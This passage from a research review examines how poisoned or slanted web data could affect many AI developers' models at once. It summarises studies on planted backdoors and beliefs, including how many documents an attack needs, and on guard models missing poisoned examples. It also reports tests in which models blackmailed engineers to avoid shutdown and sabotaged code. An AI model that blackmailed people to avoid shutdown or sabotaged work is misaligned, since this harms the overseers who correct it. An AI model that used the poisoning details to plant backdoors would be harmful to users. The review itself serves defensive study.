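| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 600 million to 7 billion | gibberish or a copy of the prompt after a trigger | persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 600 million to 7 billion | unsafe answers after a trigger | no measurable effect |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 600 million to 7 billion | false facts and product preferences | persisted |
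| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | company preferences | mostly gone in the larger models |
| Hu and colleagues | 600 million to 4 billion | an attacker's command after a trigger | persisted, most strongly in the largest model |

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted four kinds of behavior at a rate of 0.1% and then put each model through two stages of post-training, first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four behaviors survived, including belief manipulation, which covered product preferences (HP printers over Epson) and factual errors (the Yangtze is longer than the Nile). The backdoor that makes a model output gibberish survived even at 0.001%.

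The backdoor meant to make the models give unsafe answers did not persist. With the trigger in the prompt, the models often wrote incoherent text, but they were not consistently less safe than clean models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complicated pattern. The team trained them on only about 5% of the text used for the full version of the open model it copied.

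Graf and colleagues found that the effect persisted less. At the 0.1% rate, instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model but under 15% in the two largest. After tuning, the largest model's preference for the attacker's company was only 2.6 points higher than a clean model's. That gap could easily be due to chance, because each pair of companies was compared only 20 times. When the planted passages had no labels such as "User" or "Q", which makes them more like ordinary web text, the two largest models showed no measurable effect after tuning.

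These two results are hard to reconcile. The studies used different models, planted text and post-training, and Zhang's largest model was five times the size of Graf's. Zhang's 7-billion-parameter model kept its planted beliefs, so Graf's trend may not mean that large commercial models would lose theirs. The safer conclusion is that persistence depends on the details of training.

A newer experiment shows the opposite trend with size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) run an attacker's command. They trained agents of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with the same 0.1% share of poison. After clean post-training, given 32 attempts at each test prompt, the smallest agent issued the command at least once on 13.1% of prompts and the largest on 92.7%. The backdoor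 hardly changed during the last two stages of post-training.

That result is for a trigger that could appear naturally in a user's request. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%. It fell to 1.4% in a single training run where Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents. Souly needed only a tenth as many documents for gibberish, so the number needed probably depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

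Post-training may weaken beliefs more easily than backdoors because it includes many questions about ordinary subjects, while a model that never sees the trigger during post-training isn't trained to respond to it differently. This is only a guess, though, and Souly and colleagues found that post-training can remove a backdoor even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. After they trained their German-switching models on German questions with English answers, Pythia almost stopped switching. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to under 30%.

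But that training targeted the planted behavior, and a real developer might not know which behavior to target. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, because none of their backdoors has been shown to survive realistic post-training.

### What would have to match between developers?

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, but this probably wouldn't stop an attack. Each model uses the same tokenizer in training and in use, so it can learn a planted phrase however the tokenizer splits it. Zhang and Hu assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the tokenizer or the developer's chat format. Their planted chats used other models' formats, and some of the behaviors still survived. In Hu's experiment, though, chats worked much less well than ordinary prose.

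The mix of clean data doesn't have to match either, at least for a simple backdoor, since Souly's 250 documents worked alongside very different amounts of it. For a planted belief, the amount of material on the same subject in each developer's corpus could matter a lot. A developer with a licensed archive of aviation news, for example, might be better protected against a false claim about Boeing than one that relies on web pages.

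The number of planted documents that reach each model matters more. In Souly's results, the threshold for a gibberish backdoor is somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. Suppose a web snapshot contains 5,000 planted documents, and one developer's filters keep 6% of them while another's keep 2%. The first developer trains on 300 and probably gets a backdoored model, but the second trains on 100 and probably doesn't. A much larger attack would put both developers over the threshold.

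The number of poisoned examples needed can depend on the training settings. Souly and colleagues planted the German switch in GPT-3.5 through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes in response to each example. At the highest rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time, while at a rate 16 times lower it took 90. Two developers could therefore train on the same planted documents and get different results.

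Developers would probably differ most in post-training. They choose their own examples and mostly keep them private, and the experiments show that these choices can determine whether a planted behavior survives. Some developers also train on more carefully selected text near the end of pretraining, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this affects poisoning.

The most direct test would be to train models on the same poisoned corpus using several developers' recipes, with different model designs, filters and post-training, and see which models change. None of the four pretraining studies did this. Each varied model size or the amount of poison but kept the rest of the recipe much the same. The exception was Souly's separate test on Pythia, which planted a different behavior.

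The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, trained models from several developers on the same poisoned datasets, each meant to give a model a hidden liking for a person, a country or a religion. Most of the models acquired it, including GPT-4.1 and open models from Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The strength of the effect varied in ways that would be hard to predict:

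| Model | Liking for Ronald Reagan | Liking for Catholicism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 12B (Google) | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B (Alibaba) | 96% | 12% |

The percentages are success rates on the researchers' test questions, and models trained on clean versions of the data scored zero. Both datasets changed all three models, so one set of documents can affect several companies' models. But Qwen was the most affected by one dataset and the least affected by the other, so the size of the effect on one model is a poor guide to its size on another.

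The attacker's task in the main experiments was much easier than poisoning the web, because every example in the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Planted documents would be a tiny fraction of a web corpus. Draganov and colleagues also found that the percentage of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number, the reverse of Souly's result. If the same holds in pretraining, a developer could weaken this kind of poison by adding more clean data.

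### Can poison pass from one model to another?

A planted claim can also reach a model through text that another model wrote. Some developers, for example, have a model rewrite documents before training. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite planted text, claims that one company was better than another remained in 65.3% of the documents, triggers for unsafe answers in 6.7%, and the random characters of the gibberish attack in 1.2%.

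Rewriting is therefore a good defense against the attack that Souly studied. If only 1.2% of the garbled documents survive rewriting, an attacker needs about 80 times as many. Rewriting does much less against planted beliefs, which Graf's larger models mostly lost in instruction tuning. A developer who uses both rewriting and instruction tuning may be better protected than either result suggests, but this is untested because Graf and colleagues didn't train models on the rewritten text.

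Developers also use models to write new training examples from scratch. A model that has learned something false could pass it on through these examples, but *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that this rarely happens by itself. Less than 0.1% of the text produced by poisoned models contained the poison, even when as much as 40% of their own training data was poisoned. This is because developers ask for examples on a wide range of subjects, and few of their requests concern the attacker's topic.

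That's reassuring for a narrow attack, but less so if the number of examples matters more than their share. One dataset in that study had 939,343 examples, so 0.1% would still be about 940. A slant that affects many subjects, such as the pro-government tilt Waight and colleagues found in Chinese answers, would also come up more often than a planted claim about printers.

In distillation, one model (the student) is trained on the answers of another (the teacher). The student can pick up a false claim that the teacher repeats. It can sometimes even pick up a preference that the teacher's answers never mention, an effect called subliminal learning.

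*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes began to name the cat as its favorite animal, although the data never mentioned cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open Qwen model.

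Cloud and colleagues found that the student generally had to start from the same base model as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A liking for cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and these changes depend on the teacher's internal structure, not on what the numbers mean. Only a student with nearly the same structure will connect those changes with cats. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text can destroy the signal.

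Later experiments suggest that a common starting model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in either direction.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen teacher wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student then named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.
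- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran many training runs on small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group. When they had different architectures, 14% did, and the effect was usually far smaller.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning passed on a backdoor and an improved ability to count letters, not just a preference for certain animals, though the effect depended heavily on the exact setup.

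For companies that train their own base models, hidden signals in numbers are therefore a much smaller worry than ordinary language. Draganov's poisoned datasets consisted of normal questions and answers, and they worked on models with different starting points. Paraphrasing the datasets didn't reliably remove the effect.

Subliminal learning matters more for developers who build on the same open base model, such as a version of Llama or Qwen. A simpler problem is that they all start with any fault the base model picked up in pretraining. What happens to that fault then depends on each developer's post-training.

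## How much harm could a shared data failure do?

Several companies' models give similarly slanted answers about certain governments, which is both the best-documented and the mildest harm from shared training data. Worse outcomes, such as a hidden command that works on thousands of AI agents, need more things to go wrong, and the evidence for them comes mostly from experiments on one model at a time.

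The table lists the possible harms roughly from least to most severe, assuming that the same bad text has already influenced several companies' models.

| Harm | What else has to happen | Nearest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slanted answers on a contested topic | People rely on the answer without comparing sources | Measurements of several companies' models |
| The same false fact in medicine or finance | Professionals act on it without checking | A harmless phrase in two companies' models, and warnings from regulators |
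| The same security flaw in many programs | Programmers use the code without noticing the flaw | AI-written code that varies less than human code |
| The same backdoor in many agents | It survives post-training, and the trigger reaches many agents | Experiments on single open models |
| Agents that misbehave without a trigger | The tendency survives post-training, and the agents have enough access to do damage | Experiments with conflicting results |
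| Checking models that miss the same faults | People let one model approve another's work | Judge models that favor models similar to themselves |

### False facts, and errors that move markets

A slanted answer does little damage by itself, but many people may read similar ones for years. Waight and colleagues measured what the models wrote but not whether it changed readers' minds, so nobody knows how large this harm is.

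A false fact can do more damage because people act on it. A wrong drug dose could hurt patients in many hospitals if several models learned it and doctors used it without checking a reference. The clearest case of the same factual error appearing in rival companies' models is still "vegetative electron microscopy", which put nobody at risk. The correct doses of common drugs also appear on many pages, so a model trained on a planted figure would see many correct ones too.

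Finance has an extra weakness because firms react to one another. Rivals can avoid a single lender's mistake, but if every lender's model underestimates the same risk, they all lose money at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, warns that shared weaknesses in AI models could lead firms to misprice credit. It also warns that firms using more advanced AI to trade could take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis, amplifying the shock.

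Regulators can't yet say how likely this is. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial authorities across countries, reports that efforts to monitor AI risks are at an early stage. It also lists market correlations among the hardest risks to monitor, partly because data are limited. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, the board recommends watching for reliance on common data or pretrained models that could cause herd behavior.

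Much of this work concerns firms' dependence on a few suppliers. A fault in shared web data could affect several suppliers at once, so a regulator who only counted suppliers would miss this risk. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members of an advisory group made a similar point about shared technical dependencies, noting that failures could be correlated "even where the underlying AI models differ".

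Even the oversight of suppliers is incomplete. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, who complained in April that the powers to supervise critical suppliers were "sitting unused". Regulators also have a more urgent concern than shared errors of judgment. In August, the chair of the Financial Stability Board (2026), Andrew Bailey, identified the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk as the most urgent.

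### The same flaw in many programs

An attacker who finds a security flaw in one company's software often needs a different flaw to attack the next company. That could change if programmers at both companies accept similar code from AI models.

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared models' solutions to coding problems with solutions written by people, and found that GPT-4's correct solutions used a narrower range of algorithms. They worry that similar code could give several large technology companies similar vulnerabilities, but they did not measure this.

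Less varied code isn't necessarily less secure. The models favored correct and efficient solutions, and if a flaw recurs in the same form, defenders as well as attackers can search for it. Wu and colleagues also suspect that post-training causes most of the loss of variety, so shared web data may not be the cause. Still, curation is a poor safeguard against bad code, since the filters for a public code corpus accepted deliberately faulty code almost as often as ordinary code.

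### A backdoor in many agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can send messages, change files or spend money. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested whether an attacker could make agents leak a user's private information whenever a trigger appeared. They tried three routes:

- supplying some of the examples that a developer uses to fine-tune an agent
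- publishing a base model that already contains the backdoor
- putting instructions on websites or in tools that a stronger "teacher" agent visits while it collects training examples for a smaller agent

All three routes worked in tests of customer service and web browsing. With the first route, poisoned agents did ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who checked only performance would not have noticed the poisoning. With the third, attackers poisoned between 2 and 5% of the training examples, and the resulting agents leaked data in more than 90% of tasks when the trigger was present.

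More training didn't remove the backdoors. The backdoored base models still leaked data at least 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Rewarding a poisoned agent for completing tasks correctly raised its success rate from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked almost every time. The researchers also had four guard models screen the poisoned examples from the first and third routes. Only one ever caught more than half, and only for one route on one benchmark.

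These experiments involved fine-tuning, not pretraining on web pages. To make the backdoored base models, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned between a quarter and half of the training examples, a far larger share than anyone could plant in a web snapshot. Even without poisoning, the instructions used in the third route fooled some agents 17% of the time in one benchmark and 41% in the other.

The third route is the closest to a shared data failure, because several developers' teacher agents could visit the same website. But the researchers attacked only one training process at a time. To affect many companies' agents, a backdoor would have to survive several kinds of post-training. The trigger would then have to reach many agents before anyone noticed the first leaks and blocked it.

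### Do stories about bad AI make models misbehave?

Shared training text might also make agents misbehave without an attacker. The web has many novels, news stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and almost every developer trains on some of them. A model could learn from them that this is how an AI is supposed to act.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a tempting but harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. For some scenarios, the researchers had written matching documents, which made up about 1% of the training text for two of the models. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

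| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect, and only on scenarios that matched them. After post-training, the model trained on them chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. But when Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

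Removing text about AI made a bigger difference, which suggests that existing web text matters. However, the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including neutral discussion of AI, so the experiment can't show that the negative stories were responsible. The researchers also couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so chance may explain some of the differences.

A test on a more advanced model had less worrying results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents about misbehaving AI. A second copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training.

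On scenarios like Tice's, the copy that had read about misbehaving AI behaved worse than the copy that had read about good behavior, as expected, but the gap was smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the copies showed no consistent difference. On some tests, the copy that had read about misbehaving AI behaved better. OpenAI cautions that it tried only one kind of document, added at one stage of training.

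Anthropic's researchers think web text affected their own models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had included almost no examples of agents using tools. They think that in those situations the model fell back on expectations about AI learned in pretraining, many of them probably from science fiction. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic more directly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

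The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to that character. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. But this training might have helped even if the explanation is wrong.

Anthropic found similar behavior in other companies' models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Shared web text could explain why models from different companies misbehave in similar ways, but so could similar gaps in their safety training.

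### When the checker has the same blind spot

Developers use models to grade other models' answers and to select training examples. If the checking model has learned the same falsehood as the model it checks, it may approve that falsehood. This could be the most serious failure in the first table, because a faulty checker can let through any of the other failures in the table.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models that resemble them. They measured similarity as

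κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models with the same accuracy. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would both be right on 49% of them and choose the same wrong option on 3%, so expected agreement is 52%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 76% of the time, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

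Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

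An AI judge without an answer key will almost inevitably miss some errors, because it tends to accept any answer it would have given itself. A judge that can run code or consult a trusted reference should be less vulnerable.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that κ was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, models may become less useful for checking other models as people rely on them more to do so. But tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys can also raise κ, as in other studies of correlated errors. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the judges' bias, and they didn't test whether shared training data causes the similarity.

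### The case against worrying

A skeptic could accept all these results and still doubt that a shared data failure would be catastrophic. The known effects are mostly small or narrow. Instruction tuning removed most of the company preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted in their larger models, and training on text about misbehaving AI made no consistent difference to OpenAI's model in realistic tests. Developers also filter data and post-train models in different ways, so the same text can affect one model strongly and another hardly at all.

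People would also notice some shared errors quickly. If every major chatbot recommended the same dangerous dose of a common drug, doctors and pharmacists would probably spot it soon. A catastrophe would therefore need a hidden trigger that gets through several companies' filters, survives their post-training and reaches many agents with enough access to do serious damage. Using the trigger could expose it, so an attacker might get only one chance.

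Shared data may also add little to the existing risk. If most people use one of two or three assistants, a fault in any one of them already affects a huge number of users, whether or not the others have it.

These are good reasons to think the worst cases are unlikely, but people don't always notice problems quickly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had already learned "vegetative electron microscopy", yet the phrase attracted wide attention only in 2025. A slanted political answer may be even harder to spot, because people disagree about what a fair answer is.

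Hidden behavior is even harder to find, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. Boisvert's agents did their normal work well, and most of the guard models missed the poisoned examples. The lack of a known case in commercial agents is therefore only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. However, nobody has shown that a single set of planted web pages can put a working backdoor into several companies' agents.

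When models share a fault, customers also lose their usual protection of switching to another supplier. Spiro gives three conditions for harm: models must be biased, their biases must be correlated so that changing provider doesn't help, and people must adopt those biases. His forecasting study found no clear evidence that people do adopt them. But agents can do harm even if nobody adopts their beliefs. If two developers trained on the same planted text, a company that replaced one developer's compromised agent with the other's could end up with the same backdoor.

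## What would make models less exposed to the same bad data?

Developers can all safely share some defenses, such as checking that a file hasn't changed since someone saved it, because these involve no judgment about what is true. Blocklists and quality filters depend on such judgments. They do more against propaganda, but a mistake in a filter that everyone uses adds the same fault to every model. None of these defenses can supply pages that a censor has kept off the web.

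### Protecting the snapshot

A defense built into a shared dataset can protect everyone who downloads it. For datasets that are only lists of addresses, the main defense is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash next to each address. Developers who download the file compute its hash and discard the file if the two codes differ. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can still change the file, but developers who check the hash won't train on the altered version.

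Hash checks also discard many harmless files. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million captioned images, with what was at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, even though websites often resize or re-encode images for ordinary reasons. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

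Developers also have to check the hashes. Two older face datasets already came with hashes, yet of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

Against edits timed to get into a Wikipedia snapshot, Carlini and colleagues propose two changes:

- Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. Its English editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If copying took 24 hours and the attacker couldn't predict an article's turn, a bad edit would have only about a 10% chance of being live at the right moment.
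- Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that remains would fall from 50% to 10%.

These estimates come from past edits, not from a trial. Both changes would help less with articles that get little attention and with smaller language editions, where editors take longer to notice vandalism. An attacker with several accounts could also keep restoring the edit.

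Neither change suits Common Crawl, which has no editors to correct its pages. A hash can confirm that a developer's copy of a snapshot is the one Common Crawl released, but not that the pages were accurate when the crawler saved them.

A developer could instead compare several snapshots and keep a passage only if it appears in two monthly releases. This would remove a false paragraph that was online for a day. But about a third of the addresses in the August 2026 release were new, so they have no earlier version to compare. Legitimate pages also change often, and the rule would keep any falsehood that stays online. Comparison may be more useful for old articles, because a newer snapshot can show that a newspaper has since corrected or retracted a story.

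### Cleaning the text

Developers can search a public crawl for known propaganda networks before they train on it. DFRLab did this for the Pravda network, using a dashboard from the research group CheckFirst that tracks the network's articles. DFRLab recommends such audits especially for open models and smaller developers, which it considers more likely to use public data without rigorous filtering. One group can do the search and share the list of domains with everyone.

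An audit finds only the networks someone has already exposed. The Pravda network added 41 domains in nine months of 2022, so a blocklist goes out of date quickly. The text also spreads to sites that aren't on the list, as Tilde found with Russian propaganda and Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state wording.

Limiting near-duplicate text removes extra copies of a story, whichever sites carry them. Suppose 300 sites carry the same false story with small changes, and 20 journalists each write their own accurate article. If deduplication keeps one copy of the false story, accurate articles outnumber it 20 to 1. But this works only if the copies have similar wording. A text comparison won't match the Pravda network's translations with one another, and an operator could have a language model reword every copy.

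*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends deduplication and a consensus rule that Carlini and colleagues had suggested. Under this rule, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison many sites.

For news, the consensus rule could favor the Pravda network because it publishes one story on many sites. In the example, the false story appears on 300 sites and each accurate article appears on only one. The rule therefore has to count independent publishers rather than sites, which is hard when an operator hides that its sites are connected. The rule would also reject a true story that only one local newspaper had reported.

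The guidance also recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. Later experiments give this mixed support. More clean text made no clear difference to Souly's gibberish backdoor, but the share of poisoned examples did matter in Draganov's fine-tuning tests.

### Checking and repairing a trained model

If bad text gets through, a developer can look for its effects in the finished model. Reese and colleagues describe two ways to search for a backdoor:

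- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It's fast, but it works best on small models and when researchers have other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.
- Trigger inversion works backward from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably the most successful method in the US research program's competitions, but it takes much more computing power.

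Neither method is a dependable defense for today's large language models. They have too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models. Searching for triggers also can't be expected to find a planted belief, which has no trigger.

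Models can also develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows include grass. Finding something suspicious in a search therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The search could still help find shared faults, since models trained on the same pictures or text may learn the same bad shortcut.

When a model repeats a suspicious phrase, its developer can search the training corpus for that phrase and find the pages it may have come from. Other developers can then look for those pages in their own data. Outsiders can search an open corpus in the same way, but for most commercial models they have to rely on memorization tests. Text search is also much better at tracing a copied phrase than a political slant that the model expresses in different wording.

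Testing models in several languages, as Waight and colleagues did, is easier for outsiders because it requires only the models' answers, so one group can test the whole industry. But the method can miss a slant that is equally strong in every language, as it nearly did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so testers should also compare each answer with reliable sources.

Even a known fault is difficult to repair. A little further training greatly weakened one of Souly's backdoors, so DFRLab's view that only full retraining works is too strong if the aim is just to change how the model behaves. But Boisvert's backdoors survived much more further training, so the method isn't reliable.

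Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove something it has learned. Reese and colleagues report that nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that no part of the backdoor remains.

Retraining from scratch on a corpus without the bad documents guarantees that the new model hasn't learned from them directly. But each affected developer has to pay for its own retraining, and retraining removes only the faults that someone has found. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" stayed in OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, even though the company trained new models in between.

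### Blocking bad pages in search

Blocking is much easier in retrieval, because an assistant can stop using a site immediately. If the search engine removes the site from its index, that protects every assistant that uses the engine, whereas a block by a single assistant leaves the others able to find the site.

An assistant can also use ratings of news sites to choose between sources. Ratings should help against new propaganda sites, but less against a bad page on a trusted site. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, Gemini already used or cited planted pages far more often when they were on an established site. A rating based on a site's age or reputation could increase that tendency.

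When a topic has no good sources, blocking the bad page leaves the assistant with nothing to cite. It should then tell the user that it found no reliable source. In Guerra's experiment, most answers that used or cited planted pages gave no such warning.

### When everyone uses the same defense

Suppose a blocklist misses 10% of propaganda sites and wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones. The table compares five developers who all use this list with five who each make their own. The separate lists have the same error rates as the shared one, but their mistakes are independent.

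| Outcome for one site | One shared list | Five separate lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A propaganda site gets past at least one developer | 10% | 41% |
| A propaganda site gets past all five | 10% | 0.001% |
| At least one developer blocks an honest site | 1% | 4.9% |
| All five block an honest site | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

Separate lists make it more likely that at least one developer makes a mistake, but very unlikely that all of them make the same one. Real lists would fall between the two columns, because their makers often rely on the same ratings and news reports. A small developer may also be unable to make a list as accurate as the shared one, which would make its own model worse.

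A censor could also target a shared list. Some lists already include sites that governments have singled out, such as the sanctioned domains that Tilde blocked. Another government could label an exile newspaper as extremist and press the list's maintainer to add it. If every developer applied updates automatically, one decision could remove the newspaper from all their future training data. The same could happen with a quality classifier, but fewer people would notice because a classifier scores each page instead of listing banned names.

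Publishing every change would make this kind of interference easier to catch. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log for datasets, modeled on the logs that help expose fraudulent website security certificates. Everyone could then check that they had received the same data and look for bad entries. A blocklist could have a similar log, with a date and a reason for each addition.

Developers could also use different filters, as many already do. It is unclear how much quality their models would lose. Experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that the loss might be small for general knowledge but could matter for specialized models, such as medical ones.

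Cohen and colleagues study, in theory, how much data it takes to make models more diverse. Suppose developers divide a dataset into t independent random samples and train one model on each. If each model has a probability q of getting a particular case wrong, the chance that all t models get it wrong is qᵗ. But each model learns from only a fraction of the data. For the worst cases, they prove that the amount of data needed grows only logarithmically as the chance of joint failure falls. Making joint failure 100 times less likely, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, takes about twice as much data.

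If a censor or propagandist has changed the whole snapshot, every part of it will have the same slant. Developers then need different sources, such as licensed archives, books and their own crawls.

The NSA guidance also recommends combining the predictions of several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This advice has the same limit, since models from different companies could still have learned from the same poisoned pages. Anyone who follows it should also ask where each model's data came from.

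Developers would probably do best to share hashes, snapshots that editors have had time to correct, and audit results, but to choose their final filters separately. They would then learn about the same threats without having to make identical decisions about every page.

### What developers have to disclose

Outsiders can't tell how varied developers' sources and filters are unless developers disclose them. The European Union's AI Act has required a public summary of training content for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that trains a model on more data may have to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

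The list of scraped websites would be the most useful part for measuring overlap. Large providers are supposed to name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, and smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. An outsider could compare two developers' lists to see how many major sites they had in common. As of August 2026, however, AIAL had found no provider that named the websites it crawled.

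Even a complete summary might not show whether two developers use the same quality filter. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's section on data processing as covering the removal of illegal content and limits on text and data mining. Providers can choose to add more. Propaganda is often legal, so a provider could comply without explaining how it filters propaganda.

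Blankvoort and colleagues developed the method behind AIAL's grades, which uses 242 measures of how transparent and useful a summary is. They found only five summaries when they searched in January 2026. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they reported that the summary for Microsoft's Phi was the only one of the five to fail, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

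Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement, but those AIAL had graded by early August mostly got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Google published one document for a whole family of models, and OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. It's therefore often unclear which data went into which model.

The Commission began using its new powers in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks, and it also asked some developers about security. Other accounts differ. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, mentions only the security questions, and the Arabic-language news site Arab 48 (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing more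 than 30 companies' replies about safety and security. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but if the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or require changes.

California has had a disclosure law since 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 kinds of information that developers must publish, including the sources or owners of their datasets and whether they cleaned or modified the data. This covers filtering more directly than the EU template does. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define how detailed it must be, so a developer may be able to comply without naming its filters.

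The NSA guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organizations that use AI, such as defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It advises them to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. Two suppliers could both certify this honestly and still have trained on the same undiscovered bad pages. The guidance also advises organizations that can't vet web-crawled data themselves not to use it until there is some system for establishing trust. It acknowledges that precise methods for filtering data on this scale aren't yet practical.

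### Who monitors the shared data?

Several organizations do part of this work. The Commission collects information about training data, but its rule on summaries of that data is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. AIAL compares the summaries, though it can't see the data behind them. DFRLab has searched Common Crawl for particular propaganda networks. Financial regulators have begun to consider whether firms depend on the same models or data.

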